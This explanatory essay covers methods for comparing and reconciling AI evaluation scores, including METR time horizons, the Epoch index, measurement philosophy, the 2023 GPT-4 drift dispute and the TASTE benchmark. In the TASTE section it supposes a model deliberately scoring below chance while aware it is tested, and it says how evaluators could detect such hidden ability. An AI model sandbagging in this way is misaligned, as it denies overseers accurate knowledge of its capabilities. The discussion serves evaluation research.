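The leak makes the newer models look stronger than they are, so the new problems look harder than they are. This makes every converted score too high, most of all for the weakest models. The new problems themselves are sound, so searching them for contamination would find nothing.

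Chained conversions of this kind assume that each of the two steps would be the same in both groups. The team can't check this directly, since no model took both sets of problems, but it can compare the shared items with one another. If 10 of them became far easier for the newer models and the other 40 changed only moderately, the team should drop the 10 and calculate again. This won't work if most of the shared items leaked.

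School tests have had a milder version of the problem. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on NAEP. According to the Council, teaching gradually moved towards what the state tests covered, so those tests became easier for each new group of pupils and the original links to NAEP went out of date.

Small groups are another difficulty. A national study of reading tests in the 1970s used groups of about 5,000 pupils to link eight tests. The mathematics team has only ten models in each group, so its conversion could easily be wrong by a few points even without a leak.

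### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses an outside unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task, instead of converting scores between tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had a similar idea in 1905, when their intelligence test expressed a child's result as an age.

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR has no usable measurement for 29% of tasks in the current version and relies on an expert's estimate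 for those.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit that model's results. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which log₂ t = α/β. With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, it is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same curve gives a horizon of only 26 minutes for an 80% chance of success.

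AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

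### From version 1 to version 1.1

METR published its first estimates in March 2025 and added estimates for new models during the year. In January 2026 it replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some because their instructions were confusing or a model could cheat on them (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI.

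METR ran 14 of its 33 models on the new version. For seven of them, it published both estimates side by side.

| Model | Version 1, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
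| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates fell for the old models and rose for the recent ones, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the new software. When it ran three models on the new tasks in both the old and new software, each model's two horizons differed by no more than three minutes.

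The numbers can also change without any model being rerun. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). METR warns that as the suite saturates, the results become more sensitive to such choices.

### Which requirements hold across the versions

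The two versions come closest to meeting the same-construct requirement, since both consist mostly of software tasks and share many of them. But METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better suite.

The two versions are not equally reliable for the strongest models. Opus 4.5's 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes in version 1 and from 170 to 729 in version 1.1. If a minute is supposed to mean the same in both versions, they also fail the equity requirement, because GPT-5's developer would prefer version 1.1 and anyone promoting GPT-4 would prefer version 1.

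Symmetry is less of an obstacle. All seven models stay in the same order in both versions, so a curve could convert old horizons to new ones and back. But the curve might not suit every group of models. The estimates for Anthropic's three models rose by 7% to 18%, while those for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 rose by 29% and 55%. If that pattern held for more models, the versions would fail population invariance, but five models with such wide intervals are not enough to tell whether it would.

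The link between the versions is therefore a calibration at best. This affects one of METR's trend lines, which combines version 1.1 estimates with version 1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined line gives almost exactly the same doubling time as before, 196 days. But METR did not run those three models on the new tasks, and the horizon estimates for both versions of GPT-4, the oldest models it did compare, fell by a third or more. If the estimates for the three earlier models would have fallen similarly, the combined line understates the growth.

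### The harder tasks of November 2026

In a progress report the month after Version 1.1 came out, METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning that Version 1.1 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also added open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

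A 27-hour horizon on the new tasks and a 12-hour horizon from version 1.1 are both in hours, but an evaluator who wants to compare them should look for models that were run on both suites. The open-ended tasks are a bigger problem because designing a useful evaluation, for example, takes judgement that an automatically checked programming task may not require. A single horizon for both kinds of task would therefore measure a new mixture of abilities.

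### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder than MMLU, though it is difficult to say by how much. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, deals with this by using models as the link. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks, giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. In outline, the expected score is

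1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose one model scores 50% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, and a second model scores 90% and 50%. If both slopes are 1, each model's results show that the new benchmark is 2.2 units harder than the old one. A third model that takes only the new benchmark and scores 90% then has a capability 4.4 units above the old benchmark's difficulty, so it should score about 99% on the old benchmark. The first two models link the benchmarks, as shared items did in the mathematics example, and they can mislead in the same way. If the second model had memorised answers to the new benchmark, that benchmark would look too easy and the estimate of the third model's capability would be too low.

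The index meets the symmetry requirement because its formula works in both directions. It doesn't meet the equal-reliability requirement, because benchmarks differ in length and noise. The same-construct requirement is the hardest to judge. The National Research Council says that calibration by item response theory works only when all the items assess the same material, and the index covers many subjects. Epoch AI's finding of a single main dimension partly supports treating those subjects as one construct, but the remaining variation, "Claudiness", suggests that a conversion based on Claude models would not suit every other model.

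Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to anything outside them, but that a point on its scale therefore has no plain meaning like "an hour of human work". The size of a point may also differ between versions of the index. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 a year since late 2024. The periods differ, so these figures alone don't show that OpenAI is ahead of the general trend.

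### What a common scale can hide

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data, replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that relates the time a task takes a person to its difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks in that range are about equally hard for models. A model therefore needs to improve much less to move from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold rise. The flat stretch may also help explain why the estimates for GPT-4 moved so much between versions, since a small change in the success rate there moves the horizon a long way.

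The psychologist Louis Thurstone made a similar complaint about the Binet–Simon test in 1925. Moses quotes him as saying that the questions were "unduly bunched at certain ranges and rather scarce at other ranges". Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the present line. A new stretch of the curve might be flat or steep, and fitting a straight line would not show which.

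Two scales can also give different impressions of one model. Some commentators panicked when Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range in May 2026. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on the Epoch index, which covers more than software, and that METR's standard of success half the time is low. Both scales could be accurate if the model had improved more at software than at other things.

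Critics also compare the scales with ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google, and that the overestimate is growing. In OpenAI's figures, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The completion rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

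These figures are consistent with METR's, which come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. But because hours are a familiar unit, a reader who sees "27 hours" could easily and wrongly assume that it applies to any 27-hour job.

### Why a trend can survive a rough link

People who use these charts to follow progress can reply that they don't need interchangeable scores. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor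 of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their results also support this reply. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the rescaled points almost matched METR's original chart. METR's method may have tracked general ability at these tasks fairly well even where its conversion to minutes was off.

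The reply works only for errors that affect short and long tasks alike. Version 1.1 lowered the estimates at the bottom of the scale and raised them at the top, and that alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth. ErnestScribbler describes another possible error that would affect short and long tasks differently, and the public data can't rule it out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

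A claim that progress is speeding up needs a better scale than a claim that progress continues, because it compares the size of steps at different points on the scale. A model that improved at a steady rate would seem to speed up as it crossed the flat part of Nguyen and Fithian's curve. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before has a related weakness. It relies partly on a 1.9-times speed-up from Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

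## Explaining results that disagree

A model can get very different scores on the same test. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, gave two results for GPT-6.2 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the model scored 100% with a harness called the provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard one. Perhaps the standard harness hinders the model, and the lower score understates its ability. Or perhaps both scores are accurate, and the two harnesses test different abilities.

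### Error or a different quantity

The philosopher Eran Tal argues that whenever two measuring procedures disagree, scientists must decide whether at least one result is inaccurate or the procedures measure different quantities. Evidence alone can't settle this, because there could always be a *systematic error*, one that shifts every reading in the same direction.

Suppose two instruments in the same water bath consistently read 70 and 66 degrees. One scientist says that both measure temperature and one reads four degrees too high. Another says that they measure different quantities, and both readings are correct. If the gap later grows to six degrees, the first scientist can say that the error has grown, and the second can say that the difference between the two quantities has grown.

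A scientist can't decide whether two procedures measure the same quantity by removing all errors and checking whether the results agree, because this rule is circular. To find the size of an error, she has to compare the reading with the true value, and she can get that value only from a procedure that she already assumes measures the same quantity.

### Bridgman's rule

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a way around this in 1927. He defined each quantity by the operation that measures it, a view known as *operationalism*. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) gives the example of length. Measuring with a ruler and timing an electromagnetic pulse are different operations, so strictly they measure two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2", and a difference between their results needs no explanation.

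If the two mathematics teams likewise said that one measured "mathematics-1" and the other "mathematics-2", no procedure could be wrong. A harness that cut off long answers would count as a perfect measure of mathematics with long answers cut off. Tal lists this automatic reliability among the standard objections to operationalism, along with the vagueness of "operation". If a new prompt counts as a new operation, each prompt would test a different capability, and evaluators could hardly compare any two scores.

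Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for two quantities as long as the results agree within experimental error. This rule is sensible in practice, but we can't use it to decide which procedures belong together. If scores agree when they differ by at most three points, 70% and 66% both agree with 68% but not with each other.

### How atomic clocks settle the question

Tal's own account is *coherentist*, meaning that scientists decide both what their procedures measure and how accurate those procedures are by looking for the combination of answers that best fits their theories and results. It is also *model-based*, meaning that scientists use a model of each instrument to correct its readings for known influences, and estimate the uncertainty of each correction. They treat two procedures as measuring the same quantity if theory describes both as measuring it and the corrected results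 agree within the uncertainties.

Tal's example is atomic clocks. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation that corresponds to a particular change of state in caesium atoms. NIST's clocks in Boulder, Colorado, are about 1,650 metres above sea level, so relativity predicts that they gain about 16 billionths of a second a day on a clock at sea level. Heat radiation from the apparatus also slows a clock at room temperature by about 1.5 billionths of a second a day. Physicists calculate both effects from theory and the measured height and temperature, then correct for them before comparing clocks.

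A team's written declaration of what a test measures can establish which differences between runs count as sources of error. If the declared claim is about mathematics without tools, help from a calculator is something to remove or correct for. The definition of the second works the same way. For 30 years it didn't mention temperature, so someone could have argued that a warm clock measured the frequency of warm caesium and a cold clock measured something different, the frequency of cold caesium. In 1997 the international committee responsible for the definition specified an atom at absolute zero. No real clock can reach that temperature, so every clock now estimates an ideal quantity, and warmth counts as a source of error.

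These corrections are convincing because physicists don't choose them to close the gap between two clocks, and evaluators can follow the same principle. Suppose the second mathematics team finds that its harness cut off 20 replies, all marked wrong. It reruns those items with a higher length limit, and the model gets 12 right. The corrected score is 342 out of 500, or 68.4%, and the remaining gap of 1.6 points is within the normal variation between runs. If the team had instead assumed that all 20 answers would have been right, the two scores would have matched exactly, but the match would not have been evidence that the cut-offs explained the gap.

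If the corrected results still disagree, scientists can look for an influence they missed, increase their estimate of the uncertainty, or conclude that the procedures measure different quantities. They can still blame an unknown error, but they should name a possible cause that others can test.

AI evaluators have no theory like relativity that predicts how much a new prompt should change a score, so they have to estimate most corrections by experiment. Tal doubts that the gradual refinement that worked for physical quantities will settle whether questionnaires measure well-being, partly because that question involves ethical judgements. A capability such as "good research judgement" may be more like well-being than like time.

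### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a related circular problem, the *experimenter's regress*, in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. When nobody knows the correct result of an experiment, scientists judge a result by whether the experiment was a good one, but they can tell whether it was good only by whether it gave the correct result.

Collins's best-known case is the search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other laboratories built similar detectors and found nothing. Which detectors were poor depended on whether waves of that strength existed. Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they disagreed about which experiments were competent. By the mid-1970s nearly all of them had rejected Weber's claim,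 but Collins argued that the experimental results alone had not forced them to.

Collins had also studied laboratories that tried to copy a new type of laser. There the regress didn't arise, because anyone could tell whether a copy worked by seeing if it vaporised concrete. A single mathematics item is similar, since anyone can check the answer. But nobody can look up how good a model is at mathematics to decide which of two scores is right.

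The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can *calibrate* an instrument by testing it on a signal they already understand. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors to confirm that the detectors would register them, and their method of analysis picked up such pulses better than Weber's did. They also found that a programming error in Weber's work had produced false signals. Weber claimed that his detector and one in Rochester had registered the same events, but the laboratories had used different time zones, and the "simultaneous" events were about four hours apart. The critics could identify these mistakes without knowing whether gravitational waves existed.

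Collins objected that calibration assumes the artificial pulse is enough like a real wave. Weber made this argument himself, saying that real waves might have a different shape that suited his analysis. His critics then tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras argued in 2002 that the regress is a version of an ancient sceptical argument, and that scientists escape it the way people escape other doubts, by giving reasons until one side runs out of good ones. Franklin's reply seems strong enough for practical purposes, because researchers can often test the assumption of similarity that calibration rests on.

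Evaluators can calibrate a scorer by giving it 50 correct answers in various formats and 50 wrong ones. They can calibrate a whole setup with a reference model, whose parameters they have downloaded and know to be unchanged. If the reference model scores the same under both mathematics teams' setups, the setups are less likely to have caused the gap. Collins's objection applies here too, because a change of prompt or scaffold can affect one model and not another. Using a reference model from the same family, or several different ones, would make it safer to assume that the tested model responds to the setups in the same way.

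### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, each version had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the result seemed to prove it.

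Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that could not tell primes from composites would therefore have scored 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor also tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the original paper contained no evidence of a loss of capability.

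Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the final figures cover more tasks.

| Test of GPT-4 | Version of the paper | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | First | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | Later | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 50 programming problems, with replies run exactly as written | Both | 52% | 10% |
| The same replies with non-code text removed | Later | 52% | 70% |
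| Counting "happy" numbers | Later | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The March version still looks much better in the second row, but the choice of composites matters. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes, both above 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A program that answered "prime" unless the last digit was even or a 5 would get all 500 primes and about 337 composites right, which gives it the same 84% score as the March version.

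This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. When Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March replies, they found mostly sound reasoning and seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that in most cases the model listed the possible factors but never divided by them. They would have considered a reply clear evidence of reasoning if it gave the remainder for each division.

The happy-number test is better evidence that something important had changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1² + 3² = 10, and then 1² + 0² = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range. When Chen and colleagues told it to reason step by step, the March version wrote an average of 2,163.5 characters per reply. The June version did not follow the instruction and averaged 10. Without the instruction,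 the scores work out at 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the March version was far ahead only when it wrote out its working.

The model had therefore changed, but the test can't show whether the June version had lost the ability or just wasn't using it. A prompt that got it to write out the steps would have helped settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), summarising the dispute that October, said that eliciting the capability now took slightly different prompts. Their argument also relied on the view that models gain capabilities in pre-training, and that later fine-tuning only brings them out or suppresses them. Developers now teach mathematics and programming in later stages of training, so this view may not hold for a model from 2026.

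In the programming test, the June version had started adding text around its code, which stopped the replies from running. With that text removed, the June version solved more problems than the March version. The original scoring tested whether a model could return only working code. That mattered to a company whose software ran the replies automatically, but it is a different capability from programming.

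### Models that judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. There is no answer key for which proposal is better, so the benchmark relies on researchers' scores. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a language model from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. A model is correct if it prefers the proposal that researcher scored higher. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, reached 60%, and guessing gives 50%.

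Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Suppose another team reran the test with a newer model, which scored 35%. Newer models do better on most tests, so this result would need an explanation.

Chance is the simplest explanation. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so only a score below about 40% would be hard to attribute to luck. The true margin is probably wider because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Luck may also have helped Fable 5, since if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, which is some evidence of real ability. Testing on new pairs would show whether either result was luck.

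The procedure may also have differed. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so they averaged over both orders. They also ran every model at maximum effort. The easiest way to check for a difference in procedure is to include Fable 5 in the rerun as a reference model. If it no longer scores about 60%, the setup has probably changed.

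A score well below chance needs a different explanation, because a model that was guessing should be right about half the time. The model may be relying on something that favors the wrong answer. Each proposal answered a question, and both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well it did so. Models still gave this a lot of weight when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Removing the question improved models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. If the newer model makes the same mistake more often, its errors should also be concentrated in same-question pairs, and removing the question should reduce them.

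A model could also score below chance on purpose. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Awareness alone would be weak evidence of deliberate failure, since a model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can. If the newer model were hiding its ability, its score should be low on both types of pair and higher when the same choice came up in ordinary work.

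The labels may be poor. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so some labels may reflect one person's taste. A new group of experienced researchers could judge the pairs where several strong models chose the same proposal but the label was the other one, without seeing the label. If they usually made the same choice as the models, the low scores would be partly due to errors in the benchmark.

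TASTE may also measure something different from other tests of research judgement. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of experiments for a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out. In *TastyBench*, another test of "research taste", models predict how quickly papers gain citations. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts, who needed about 2.3 times as much computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place on TasteVal, although Mowshowitz says that critics have found problems with the test and that some of its content may have leaked.

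The shared label covers several different tasks, a problem Feest calls conceptual scope. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing experiments and judging what is worth studying may therefore be separate abilities, in which case a model could lead TasteVal and still do badly on TASTE. One could test this by writing one set of proposal pairs with the same research question but different designs, and another with equally good designs but different questions. If the explanation is right, the models that lead TasteVal should do well only on the first set.

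### An order of checks for the four-point gap

The two mathematics teams should check their saved records first. This takes little effort, and a mistake in the records would make the later experiments misleading.

| Check | Finding | What it counts for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the published scores and how each team calculated them | One team has corrected its score or left out some items | Error |
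| 2. Compare the items and answer keys, then mark all 1,000 replies under one rule | The gap disappears | Error, or a different capability if one rule also tested formatting |
| 3. Look at refusals, crashes and cut-off replies | Crashes or cut-off replies account for the lost marks | Error |
| | New refusals, or answers from another model, account for them | A changed system |
| 4. Run both setups again, five times each, on the same days | Both setups now average about 66% | A changed model or service |
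| | Both average about 70% | A low second run, through chance or a temporary fault |
| | The averages are still four points apart | A difference between the setups |
| 5. Run a reference model through both setups | It also loses about four points under the second setup | A difference between the setups that affects more than one model |
| 6. Exchange the settings one at a time | One setting gives the model a tool or part of the solution | A different capability |
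| | One setting makes the harness lose correct answers | Error |

The first check is worth doing even for a large company's figures. Fortune (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra to show that the company had changed the model's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The company also changed the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Anyone comparing the earlier figures with the later ones would have found a discrepancy that had nothing to do with the models.

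Refusals are worth checking early because they can have a large effect on results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. The model ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

The fourth check depends on how close the old score should be to the new average. If repeated runs vary as much as in the earlier example, a single run should fall within about 2.4 points of the average of five others. An old score of 70% and a new average of 66% differ by more than that, which would be good evidence that the service had changed. If both setups averaged 68%, chance would be a reasonable explanation, because 70% and 66% are each two points from that average.

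A service may change while still running the same model. To show that the model itself has changed, the teams need the provider's records or, for an open model, the original files. To show that it has lost an ability, they also need to try other prompts and larger budgets, as the happy-number case suggests.

If the teams suspect that the runs tested different capabilities, they should name an ability that only one run required and use it to make a prediction. Suppose the first team's harness included a calculator. Without it, the first setup should also score about 66%, and most of the lost marks should be on items with awkward arithmetic. Rewriting those items with easier numbers should narrow the gap between the two original setups. If it doesn't, the calculator probably isn't the explanation.

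The disagreement may have more than one cause. Of the 20 missing marks, 12 might come from cut-off replies, five from a calculator and three from chance. The teams should then correct the 12, report the calculator's effect separately and make no adjustment for the other three.
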